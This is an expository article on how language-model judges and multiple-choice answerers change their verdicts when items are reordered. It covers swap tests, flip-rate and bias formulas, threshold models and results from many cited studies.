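# Order sensitivity in language-model judgements and the theory of order-invariant computation

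## Background: a list that stands for a set

A language model is order-sensitive if it chooses a different item when the same items appear in a different order. This matters wherever a model grades answers, picks an option in a test or states a preference. A prompt is a sequence of text, so the writer has to put the items in some order, even when the order carries no information.

A user might ask a model which of two candidate answers to a question, X or Y, is better, and require it to reply "1" or "2". With X listed first, the model outputs "1". The user then swaps the answers, and the model outputs "1" again. The output is the same, but it now refers to Y instead of X, so the model has reversed its verdict.

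An item is one of the things listed, here X or Y. A slot is a place in the list, and a label is the symbol attached to a slot, here "1" or "2". The labels stayed with their slots while the items moved. With two possible verdicts and no ties, the chosen item changes exactly when the model names the same slot both times. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) checked this on all 5,720 pairs of answers in their data in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*.

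With more than two items, a verdict can change even when the item first chosen stays in the same position. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) give an example with four options in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*. The question asks which cartoon character appears on a clock, and the right answer, Mickey Mouse, is always the second option, labelled B. Reordering only the three wrong options changed the answer of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny.

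Slots and labels are harder to separate because most prompts tie them together. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose option D on 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as chance would predict. D was also the last option, so with a single ordering the result could reflect a preference for the letter or for the final slot. Rearranging the option texts while keeping the letters in order does not separate the two, since D is still last. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) notes the same overlap for cyclic orderings, where every option shifts by the same number of slots. Separating the two preferences requires shuffling the letters or dropping them. Cheng and colleagues dropped them and still found some order sensitivity.

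### Invariance and equivariance

Write the list as x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and let π be a rearrangement that moves the item in slot i to slot π(i). The rearranged list is πx. A function f is invariant if

f(πx) = f(x)

for every list x and every rearrangement π. It is equivariant if

f(πx) = πf(x),

which means that rearranging the input rearranges the output in the same way. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, set out both properties for neural networks that take sets as input, and Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*, treat them for much wider families of transformations.

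Whether the output should be invariant or equivariant depends on what it represents. The chosen item and the score a given item receives should be invariant, while the named slot should be equivariant. In the worked case, π swaps 1 and 2, and f(x) = 1, so equivariance requires f(πx) = π(1) = 2. The model returned 1, so its output was invariant when it should have been equivariant. A model that always returns "1" also satisfies the invariance formula.

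The two requirements are equivalent when all the items are different. Let g(x) be the item in slot f(x). If f is equivariant, it picks slot π(f(x)) in the rearranged list, which holds the item that was in slot f(x). So g(πx) = g(x), and the chosen item has not changed. This direction holds even if some items are the same. In practice, researchers usually convert the slot into an item before making comparisons. For example, *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) maps each verdict to the identity of the selected response. For a model that scores a whole list at once, *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) requires that, for every i, the score in slot π(i) of the rearranged list equal the score in slot i of the original.

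The task determines whether order should matter. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, define invariance as a property of the correct answer, which is the same for an input x and its reordering πx, and leave open whether a given model's output is also invariant. For many lists, such as the steps of a recipe or the messages in a conversation, order does matter. Cheng and colleagues describe a prompt as a fixed beginning, a series of exchangeable units and a fixed end. They reorder the units only where the expected answer stays the same, and they keep the order of the words within each unit. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, name several kinds of unit that can usually be reordered, including answer options, worked examples, facts in a long document and candidate solutions to be checked.

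The formulas above treat the output as fixed by the input, but many language models choose their words partly at random. For these models, the appropriate requirement is invariance in distribution, which means that every possible verdict, expressed as an item, has the same probability under every order. A single changed verdict does not refute this. Suppose a model picks X with probability 0.6 whichever way the answers are listed. Two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, even though order has no effect. An experimenter can repeat the same order as a control, or switch the randomness off. Shaik and colleagues did both. Repeating the original order changed none of 100 verdicts for any of their four models, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47. Repetition cannot replace the swap. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that two models can behave identically on one ordering,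 over any number of samples, and still reach different decisions once their answers are averaged over all orderings.

Approximate invariance is a weaker property that allows a small discrepancy. *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* (2024) uses the condition d(f(πx), πf(x)) ≤ ε for all x and all π, where d measures the distance between two outputs and ε is the tolerance. This limits the discrepancy even in the worst order. Cheng and colleagues instead match the probabilities by item, take their mean over all orders, and average each order's distance from that mean. Neither measure shows whether the chosen item stays the same, so a paper that reports small distances has not yet shown that choices are stable. If X has probability 0.51 in one order and 0.49 in the other, the average distance is 0.02 and the chosen item changes. If X goes from 0.95 to 0.60, the average distance is 0.35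 and X wins both times.

### Three tasks and the uses of their verdicts

An LLM judge is a language model asked to score or compare answers. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the item being evaluated and a context, such as a grading rubric, and returns a verdict. In pairwise judging the model compares two candidates, and in listwise judging it ranks several. A judge can also grade each answer in a separate prompt, so there is no list of candidates to reorder. Developers turned to LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which count overlaps with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended writing.

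The verdicts feed into model comparisons, reinforcement-learning rewards and the filtering of synthetic training data, according to You and colleagues. AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that ranks models, computes its headline win rate from a judge's probabilities for a single output token, according to Villuri and colleagues. Anthropic directly uses the constitution describing its Claude models' values in training, including to rank responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also lists judges that monitor the actions of autonomous agents. On a leaderboard, the effect of unstable verdicts may average out over many comparisons, provided each model appears equally often in each slot. In training data, a pair whose winner depended on the listing order teaches the next model a preference that has no basis in the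 answers.

In multiple-choice answering, the items are the options of a test question, and one of them is correct. The answer key makes it possible to measure accuracy and order sensitivity separately. A model can be insensitive to order and still be inaccurate if it chooses the same wrong option under every order.

Stated preferences, such as a shopping agent's product recommendations, have no correct answer to check against. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two product cards over 113,472 trials and had them recommend "Left" or "Right", to estimate the monetary value the models place on a seller's claim such as "best-selling". Each product came first in half of the trials, which is good experimental practice but can hide a position bias. An agent that always takes the first card chooses each product half the time, so in the pooled figures it looks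 like an agent with no preference between them. To tell the two apart, one has to check which slot won in the individual trials.

### How a decoder-only transformer reads the list

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. This is known for the main open-weight families, such as Llama and Qwen. For closed models, Alur and colleagues call the claim folklore, since the companies do not publish the designs.

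The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a row of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an operation called attention mixes information between tokens. For token i it computes a raw score z(i, j) against each token j that it may draw on, using the two tokens' vectors and weights learned in training. It then turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one:

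w(i, j) = exp z(i, j) / Σₖ exp z(i, k)

The result at token i is the weighted average Σⱼ w(i, j) v(j), where v(j) is a learned transformation of token j's vector. Later layers repeat the operation on the updated vectors.

Attention computes a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its terms. With attention alone, the model would therefore treat its prompt as a bag of words, and "the dog bit the man" would be the same input as "the man bit the dog". Ordinary transformers receive word order through a causal mask and a positional encoding. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) starts from the observation that attention alone ignores order. Its network is invariant in theory, but on real hardware the order of addition affects the last digits, and the errors build up over many layers, so the network needs higher numerical precision to be invariant in practice.

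The causal mask restricts the sums above to tokens with k ≤ i, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. This suits a model that generates text from left to right, but it creates an asymmetry between the items in a list. When answer X comes before answer Y, the vectors for Y incorporate information from X, but not the reverse. Swapping the answers reverses this dependence. The final tokens of the prompt, from which the model produces its verdict, can use information from both answers, but the vectors for those answers differ between the two orders.

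Positional encoding gives the model each token's position. An absolute encoding numbers the tokens from the start of the prompt and builds each number into the token's vector. A relative encoding makes z(i, j) depend on the distance i − j. Many current models use a version called RoPE, which rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on position. Egressy and Stühmer cite a proof that the causal mask alone is enough to reconstruct the order of the input, so removing the encoding would not by itself make a model insensitive to order.

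After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and computes the probability of each next token from the logits. To obtain a verdict, an experimenter can let the model write its reply and search the text for a decision, or stop at the first position of the reply and choose whichever permitted verdict, say "1" or "2", has the larger logit. The second method takes much less computation.

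The shortcut always yields a verdict, even when the model would have begun its reply with something else. Villuri and colleagues found that, on 12% to 49% of pairs, three small Qwen3 judges would not have begun with a verdict in at least one of the two orders. Over 924 such pairs, swapping the order changed the chosen item in 89.7% of cases with the shortcut, against 47.5% when the models wrote out their replies. For one judge, changing the labels from "X" and "Y" to "1" and "2" raised the share of pairs on which it began with a verdict in both orders from 51% to 68%. Measured order sensitivity therefore depends on the prompt and the way the answer is read as well as on the model, so two studies of the same model can disagree without either being mistaken.

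### The same problem in databases and logic

Database theorists and logicians met this difficulty long before there were language models. Ganzow and Rubin (2008) explain in *Order-Invariant MSO Is Stronger Than Counting MSO in the Finite* that database theory treats a table as a set of rows, but a computer has to store the rows in some sequence, which depends on the software and may change whenever someone adds or deletes a row. A program that sums a column of salaries gets the same total in any order, but one that returns the first salary it meets may not give the same answer. Logicians allow a query, meaning a formally stated question about the data, to use an order as long as its answer is the same under every order. This is a weaker requirement than forbidding the query to see the order. The same choice arises for a language model, which can reach an invariant verdict either by never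 receiving the order or by receiving it and computing something that does not depend on it.

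## Pairwise judging: how often the verdict follows the slot

Two answers can appear in only two orders, so the swap test needs just two prompts per pair to check a judge's verdict in both. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, traces LLM judging to Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, in 2023 and found position bias in their judges. In the same year, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and GPT-3.5 the second, according to Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*.

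### The swap test and its three scores

The experimenter takes a question and two answers, X and Y, and removes any sign of who wrote them. The judge sees X first, then Y, and names the better answer. The experimenter then swaps the answers, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and asks again. If the judge must choose a winner, naming the same slot both times means it has switched answers. Naming the first slot twice is a first-first flip, and naming the second slot twice is a second-second flip.

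In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied the test to 15 judges in over 150,000 evaluations. They took questions from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a collection of software-development tasks. The judges compared each answer with one from the old model Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and with one from a human on DevBench. The researchers scored the judges in three ways.

Repetition stability measures whether a judge returns the same verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt again. If the judge returned verdict k on cⱼₖ of the nⱼ runs of prompt j, the score over N prompts is

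RS = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ cⱼₖ / nⱼ.

A perfectly repeatable judge scores 1. With two options and three runs per prompt, as on MT-Bench, a judge that tossed a coin would still average 0.75.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same item wins in both orders. It equals one minus the flip rate.

Preference fairness measures whether the flips lean towards one slot. Let p be the number of first-first flips and r the number of second-second flips. Shi and colleagues multiply each count by its share of all flips and subtract, which looks elaborate but simplifies:

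r · r/(p + r) − p · p/(p + r) = r − p.

They then rescale the result to run from −1, for a judge that flips towards the first slot on every pair, to +1, for one that always flips towards the second. The score over n pairs is (r − p)/n, and a positive score means the judge leans towards the second slot.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent judges, with a consistency score of 0.82, so they changed their choice on 18% of pairs. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 0.57. The worst reliable result was Claude 3 Haiku's on DevBench, where its consistency of 0.23 and fairness score of 0.75 mean that it chose the second answer almost regardless of content. Judges on DevBench could also declare a tie, and a tie in one order with a winner in the other counted as a changed verdict. Answer and prompt length had very little to do with consistency.

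Four of the judges also chose the best of three answers, shown in three orders so that each answer appeared in each slot once. Consistency fell from 0.76 with pairs to 0.68 with triples for GPT-4o, from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of the fall is expected because a judge choosing at random picks the same item in both orders of a pair half the time, but in all three orders of a triple only one time in nine.

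### Why repeating one order cannot reveal a slot bias

Suppose a judge picks the first slot with probability p₁ when X comes first and p₂ when Y comes first. X then wins with probability p₁ in one order and 1 − p₂ in the other, so order invariance requires p₁ = 1 − p₂. Running the X-first prompt many times gives a good estimate of p₁ but no information about p₂. If p₁ = 1, for example, those runs can't distinguish a judge that always favours X (p₂ = 0) from one that always picks the first slot (p₂ = 1).

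Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MT-Bench. It scored 1.00 for repetition stability but changed its choice on a third of the pairs when they swapped the answers.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for the same combination in newer models. They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges in March and April 2026, with random sampling switched off. For 17 of the judges, they ran every prompt three to five times in both orders. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. They measured position bias as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B (alpha 0.992, bias 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (alpha 0.988, bias 0.125), had an alpha above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was the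 most repeatable of the 17 judges and also flipped most often, on 18.9% of items.

Measuring agreement with human graders would not have revealed the problem either. On the MT-Bench pairs where the human graders picked a winner, Qwen 3 8B matched them 81.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched them 85.1%. The two models' flip rates were much further apart, at 18.9% and 4.1%.

The main measure in Yagubyan's study is also called a flip rate, but it measures run-to-run noise, as the share of repeated runs that differ from a judge's most common verdict. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, and had flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9%. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, lowered the rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time on average, and it took 11 runs to reach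 95%. Extra runs remove only sampling noise, so if they all present the answers in the same order, the majority verdict still reflects slot bias.

The study also found that GPT-4o-mini chose answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan presents as a bias towards the first answer. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A, so the judge may have favoured its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The paper also describes the order as randomised between runs but treats A as the answer shown first, and both cannot be true throughout. If the order did vary, it caused some of the disagreement between runs. The study used only 29 questions and two judges from one company, so it is best read as a warning against relying on single runs.

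### Counting the flips towards each slot

A flip rate gives no direction, and a slot's share of wins does not give the number of flips. Together they give both. Let F₁ be the share of pairs with a first-first flip and F₂ the share with a second-second flip, so that the flip rate is F = F₁ + F₂. On a stable pair each slot wins once. On a first-first flip the first slot wins twice, and on a second-second flip it never wins. The first slot's share of all verdicts is therefore

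S = ½ + (F₁ − F₂)/2,

and solving for the two kinds of flip gives

F₁ = (F + 2S − 1)/2 and F₂ = (F − 2S + 1)/2.

A judge that flips on 40% of pairs (F) and names the first slot in 60% of its verdicts (S) must pick the first slot in both orders on 30% of pairs (F₁) and the second slot in both orders on 10% (F₂). If S is one half, the two kinds of flip are equally common, but the judge could still flip on any share of pairs, even all of them. S can differ from one half by at most F/2. These formulas apply only when every verdict names a winner, and with more than two options each slot needs a separate count.

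We can convert the scores from Shi and colleagues in the same way, since F is 1 minus the consistency (PC) and F₂ − F₁ is the fairness score. On MT-Bench, where judges had to pick a winner, Claude 3 Sonnet had a consistency of 0.59 and a fairness score of 0.32, which correspond to about 36.5% second-second flips and 4.5% first-first flips. GPT-4o, at 0.76 and −0.12, had more first-first flips (18%) than second-second flips (6%).

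A lean towards one slot in a small sample can be due to chance. If the judge has no lean, each flip is equally likely to favour either slot, like a coin toss. Out of 20 flips, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, part of the documentation of an R package for comparing texts with language models, describes an exact test on the number of flips favouring each slot. The test excludes stable pairs because they favour neither slot.

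For nine of the 17 judges, the position bias published by Norman and colleagues exceeds the limit on S. Qwen 3 8B, for example, flipped on 18.9% of MT-Bench items, which allows a bias of at most 0.095, but its published bias is 0.192. MT-Bench permits ties, and if the calculation counts a tie as a loss for the first answer, ties would move that answer's share of wins away from one half even in a judge with no slot bias. The published number may instead be the whole difference F₁ − F₂ rather than half of it, which would fit several judges closely. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but an alpha of 0.992 and a flip rate of 18.9% already establish that high repeatability and frequent flips can coexist.

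### A threshold model of slot bias

A simple model shows how a slot bias could produce flips. Let d be the quality of the first answer minus that of the second, on whatever scale the judge's computation amounts to. Suppose that being listed first adds a fixed bonus b > 0, so that the judge picks the first answer if

d + b > 0.

Swapping the answers changes d to −d. The judge picks the first slot both times if d + b > 0 and −d + b > 0, that is, if |d| < b. If |d| > b, the better answer wins in both orders.

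Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and b = 0.3. The judge flips when d lies between −0.3 and 0.3, which happens for 30% of pairs. The first slot wins whenever d > −0.3, which is 65% of the time. The formula for S also gives 65%, with F₁ = 0.30 and F₂ = 0.

In this model, the flip rate depends on the set of pairs as much as on the judge. The same bonus would flip 15% of pairs if the gaps ran from −2 to 2, and 60% if they ran from −0.5 to 0.5. Two benchmarks can therefore give very different flip rates for a judge with the same bias on both.

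In this model, a slot bias could also make a judge more repeatable. Verdicts vary between runs when d + b is close to zero. If most pairs are close in quality, a large bonus moves d + b away from zero for most of them, so the judge picks the first slot for those pairs in every run.

If the model is right, flips should be concentrated among close pairs and should all go towards the same slot.

### Close pairs and uncertain judges

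Shi and colleagues found that, as expected, consistency rose with the quality gap between the candidate model and the fixed opponent. They measured this gap by how far the candidate's win rate against that opponent was from one half, in either direction. The pattern held for each judge separately.

Part of this link follows from how they computed the gap, which counted each flip as half a win. If a candidate wins a share w of the comparisons in both orders and loses a share l in both, its overall win rate differs from one half by (w − l)/2. Since w + l cannot exceed the consistency, a measured gap of 0.4 means the consistency must be at least 0.8, however the judge works. At small gaps, consistency could take almost any value between 0 and 1. The low consistency there is therefore a real finding, but the arithmetic partly explains the high consistency at large gaps.

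Labruna and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the level of uncertainty themselves. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers, and asked every question in both orders. In the easiest version, the prompt included a passage containing the right answer, and the other option was plausible but wrong. Four of the five models were correct at least 90% of the time in either order, and moving the right answer to the second slot lowered their accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell more, from 94.0% to 84.6%.

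In the hardest version there was no passage and both answers were irrelevant to the question, with one labelled "correct" only to track the choices. Llama-3.1-8B chose the labelled answer 64.8% of the time when it came first and 10.8% when it came second. Gemini 2 favoured the second position, choosing the labelled answer 25.6% of the time when it came first and 52.2% when it came second. Both models gave invalid replies to more than a fifth of these prompts, so the exact sizes of these biases are hard to interpret. The paper tests three levels of uncertainty with no numerical scale between them, so its results cannot show that the bias grows exponentially, as it claims.

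How difficult an item is depends on the model judging it. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items in mathematics, coding and other fields in which one answer is objectively better. The average flip rate of the 17 judges rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, but it fell for the two judges that did best there.

| Judge | Alpha across repeats, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Correct on JudgeBench |
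|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.916 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |

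A judge that can solve the problem has a large d, even if people find the item hard. The last two columns are not fully independent, because a judge that flips on an item with one right answer must be wrong in one of the two orders. Norman and colleagues also switched off or tightly limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, to keep the comparison even. The judges might flip less, or more, if allowed to reason at length.

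The evidence on direction contradicts the model of a fixed bonus for the first slot. Such a bonus cannot make a judge pick the second slot in both orders, yet most judges sometimes do this and sometimes pick the first slot in both orders. It also cannot favor different slots on different tasks. GPT-4's fairness score was 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's went from 0.01 to 0.22.

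Of the models Labruna and colleagues tested, Gemma-3-12B shows the reversal most clearly because it gave almost no invalid replies. On pairs of answers to open-ended questions, it chose the first slot about 59% of the time. On 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit debating forum, where it had to pick the more persuasive reply without seeing the original post, it chose the second slot about 76% of the time. By the formula for S, at least 52% of those pairs must have flipped. All five models favoured the second reply on this task. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from online discussions, where a strong argument often answers a weaker one, but they did not test the explanation. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that the favoured slot can also change with the overall quality of the options, even within the same task.

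A verdict flips when the slot's effect is larger than the perceived gap in quality between the two answers, but that effect varies in size and sign with the task and the pair. A bias measured on one task is therefore a poor basis for correcting verdicts on another.

### Near-identical stories

If flips concentrate among close pairs, a benchmark made only of close pairs should produce many flips. Lech Mazur (2026) announced such a benchmark in April, and *Ingest* (2026), a set of third-party notes on its first release, describes how it works. For each of 193 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately made the same small change to the same short story, so the two texts were nearly identical. A judge received both versions without the editing instruction. It rated each from 1 to 7, then named a winner, declared a tie or replied that it had too little information. Twenty-seven judges compared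 every pair in both orders, giving 10,422 verdicts.

The median judge changed its choice on 44.8% of the pairs for which it named a winner in both orders. On average, the judges chose the story shown first 63.3% of the time. A judge with exactly these figures and no ties would choose the first slot in both orders on about 36% of pairs, and the second slot in both orders on about 9%. This profile combines a median with a mean, so it may not match any actual judge. It does show that the lean towards the first slot leaves a good part of the changes unexplained. If every change had favoured the first slot, a judge that chose the first story 63.3% of the time would have changed its choice on only 26.6% of pairs.

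GPT-5.4 with high reasoning had the highest flip rate in the first release, at 66.3%. Mistral Large 3 leaned towards the second story, against the general trend. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro combined a low flip rate with a clear winner on most pairs.

Xiaomi's MiMo model also had a low flip rate, 19.8%, but it declared a tie in 30% of its verdicts and named a winner in both orders on only 54.9% of the pairs. Ties can lower the flip rate in the threshold model too. Suppose a judge declares a tie whenever d + b lies between −t and t. It then names the first slot twice only if |d| < b − t, and the same item twice only if |d| > b + t. With b = 0.3, t = 0.2 and gaps spread evenly between −1 and 1, 10% of pairs are flips and 50% are stable choices. Among pairs where the judge names a winner in both orders, the flip rate is therefore 10/60, or about 17%, compared with 30% for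 a judge with the same slot bonus that never declares a tie. Ties remove close pairs that would otherwise have flipped, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of pairs it covers.

A tie may well be the right verdict on two nearly identical stories. If a developer only needs to pick the better text, a verdict that flips with the order of such stories does little harm, because either choice is nearly as good, but it does more harm when the verdicts become training data.

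The benchmark's rates do not carry over to ordinary judging. GPT-5.4 flipped on 66.3% of the near-identical stories but on only 11.4% of the MT-Bench items that Norman and colleagues used, where the answers came from different models and differed much more. The closeness of the story pairs explains why rates should be higher in general, but not why GPT-5.4 was the worst judge on the stories and only seventh worst of 17 on MT-Bench. The reasoning settings also differed, because Norman and colleagues had switched GPT-5.4's reasoning off, and neither experiment separates the effect of this difference from the effect of the task. The stories also cover a narrow range, since 188 of the 193 pairs belong to one general category and the same two models edited all of them. No human readers judged the pairs for comparison.

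Other biases can be larger than the effect of order. In *Judging the Judges*, a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues with the same short title, Soumik tested five judges on three sets of pairs. Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, while style bias, mostly towards formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Norman and colleagues report a larger position bias, 0.125, for one of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The swap test cannot detect style bias, because a judge that always picks the answer with more headings will pick the same answer in both orders and so have a flip rate of zero.

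## Multiple-choice answering: changing answers and favoured letters

Swapping two options covers both possible orders, but four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so an experimenter usually has to pick a few. Which orders they pick affects what the counts of A, B, C and D answers mean.

### Cyclic reordering

In cyclic reordering, the experimenter asks each question as many times as it has options, each time moving the last option to the top and the others down one slot. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee tested 41 open-weight models this way on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question. One question, from the school science test set ARC-Easy, is which type of energy a radiator gives off.

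| Rotation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heat | light | solar | electrical |
| 1 | electrical | heat | light | solar |
| 2 | solar | electrical | heat | light |
| 3 | light | solar | electrical | heat |

The small model Phi-3-mini answered A all four times, so it chose a different option each time and was right only once. The content still affected its probabilities, since in the last three rotations it gave "heat" between 32% and 44% and the rest to whichever option was at A.

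A model that chose "heat" every time would have answered A, B, C and D once each. The same is true of any stable question, meaning one where the model picks the same option in every rotation, right or wrong. If the K slots are numbered from 0, rotation s puts option j in slot j + s, wrapping back to 0 after the last slot, so each option appears in each slot exactly once over the K rotations. Stable questions therefore add the same number of answers to every letter, and any unevenness in the totals comes from questions where the model's choice changes between rotations.

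Rotations miss some flips, so they understate how often answers depend on order. Ok and colleagues ran some of the models on four-option questions in all 24 orders, and the average flip rate was 47.2%, compared with 37.7% over the four rotations alone. Rotations never keep the right answer in place while the wrong ones swap positions, which is the change that made LLaVA-1.5-7B switch its answer from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny. The models ranked almost the same either way, so rotations are good enough for comparing models.

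### The pooling identity

Let F be the flip rate over the K rotations. Let P(r) be the share of all answers that fall on letter r, and G(r) the same share counted over the flipping questions only. Stable questions put 1/K of their answers on each letter, so

P(r) = (1 − F)/K + F · G(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

P(r) − 1/K = F · (G(r) − 1/K).

Each letter's departure from an even share is F times its departure among the flipping questions. The standard deviation across letters, which is the root of the mean squared departure, shrinks by the same factor:

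sd(P) = F · sd(G).

The left side is the pooled spread, a common measure of letter bias, and sd(G) is the positional skew. Neither requires an answer key.

Suppose model X flips on 40% of four-option questions, and its answers to those questions are split among A, B, C and D in shares of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. The departures from 0.25 are 0.10, 0, −0.05 and −0.05, so the skew is about 0.0612 and the pooled spread is 0.4 × 0.0612, or about 0.0245. Model Y flips on 20% of questions, and its answers to them are split in shares of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15. Its skew is about 0.1225, twice as large, and its pooled spread is again about 0.0245. Over all questions, both models answer A 29% of the time, B 25%, and C and D 23% each, so a reader can't tell from the letter totals that X flips twice as often as Y.

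The formula for pairwise judges is the two-option case. The first slot's share of verdicts differs from one half by (F₁ − F₂)/2, which equals F times the difference between F₁/F and one half. As *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) pointed out, a model insensitive to order cannot have a position bias, but the reverse does not hold, because F can take any value when the skew is zero.

The identity requires a balanced set of orders, in which every option appears equally often in every slot. When Ok and colleagues drew four orders at random and used the same four for all questions, the answers to stable questions were no longer spread evenly across the slots, and the product typically differed from the measured spread by about 18%.

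### Accuracy by letter

With an answer key, an experimenter can also measure how accuracy depends on the right answer's letter. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models this way. (This is a different group from the Zheng and colleagues who introduced MT-Bench.) On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their usual order. Moving every right answer to A raised the score to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

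They summarised such differences with RStd, the standard deviation of recall across letters. Recall for C, for example, is the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is at C. If each question is asked in only one order, RStd compares different questions at each letter, so it can be above zero even if order has no effect. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) had four models score each option in a separate prompt, so the options had no order, and still obtained single-order values between 2.3 and 3.6 percentage points on MMLU. Part of the reason is that "all of the above" and similar answers are usually at D.

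Rotating the options removes this problem, because every question then appears once with its right answer at each letter. Let C be the share of questions the model gets right in every rotation, and H(j) its accuracy on the flipping questions when the right answer is at letter j. Questions with a stable wrong answer add nothing, so accuracy at letter j is C + F · H(j), and

RStd = F · sd(H).

The flip rate is a factor here too, but H and G can differ. A question on which the model moves between two wrong options counts towards the pooled spread but adds nothing to RStd.

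Moving every right answer to the same letter also understates how much reordering can lower accuracy. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023), choosing the most damaging order for each question lowered accuracy much further than putting all the right answers in any one position. Some questions fail when the right answer is at A and others when it is at D, so only a separate choice for each question catches all the failures.

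Accuracy also limits the flip rate. Over N questions and K rotations the model gives N·K·(1 − a) wrong answers, where a is its average accuracy. Each flipping question accounts for at least one of them, since a model cannot be right every time if its choice changes. Hence

F ≤ K(1 − a).

With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip.

### What the flip rate and the skew track

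Ok and colleagues treated each model on each benchmark as one case and calculated rank correlations across the cases. The flip rate had a correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, so more accurate models almost always flipped less. The skew had a correlation of only −0.33 with accuracy.

The limit on F accounts arithmetically for part of the first figure. For two-option benchmarks, the limit alone is enough to produce the observed correlation. For four-option benchmarks, it does not constrain F when accuracy is at or below 75%, and the correlation among those cases was still −0.88.

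Flips were also more common where the model was unsure. The researchers measured uncertainty by the gap between the probabilities of the two leading letters in the original order, with a smaller gap meaning more uncertainty. In the typical case, a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time. The figure was 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the gap does more than separate easy questions from hard ones. Pairwise judges showed the same pattern, with flips concentrated among answers of similar quality.

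The skew followed the model's letter prior, its tendency to pick each letter regardless of the option it labels. Ok and colleagues estimated the prior on 5% of the questions and compared it with the letters that flipping answers landed on in the other 95%. On four-option benchmarks, the two patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they reassigned the prior's values to the wrong letters, the similarity fell to −0.10. Dividing the prior out of the model's probabilities reduced the skew but hardly changed the flip rate.

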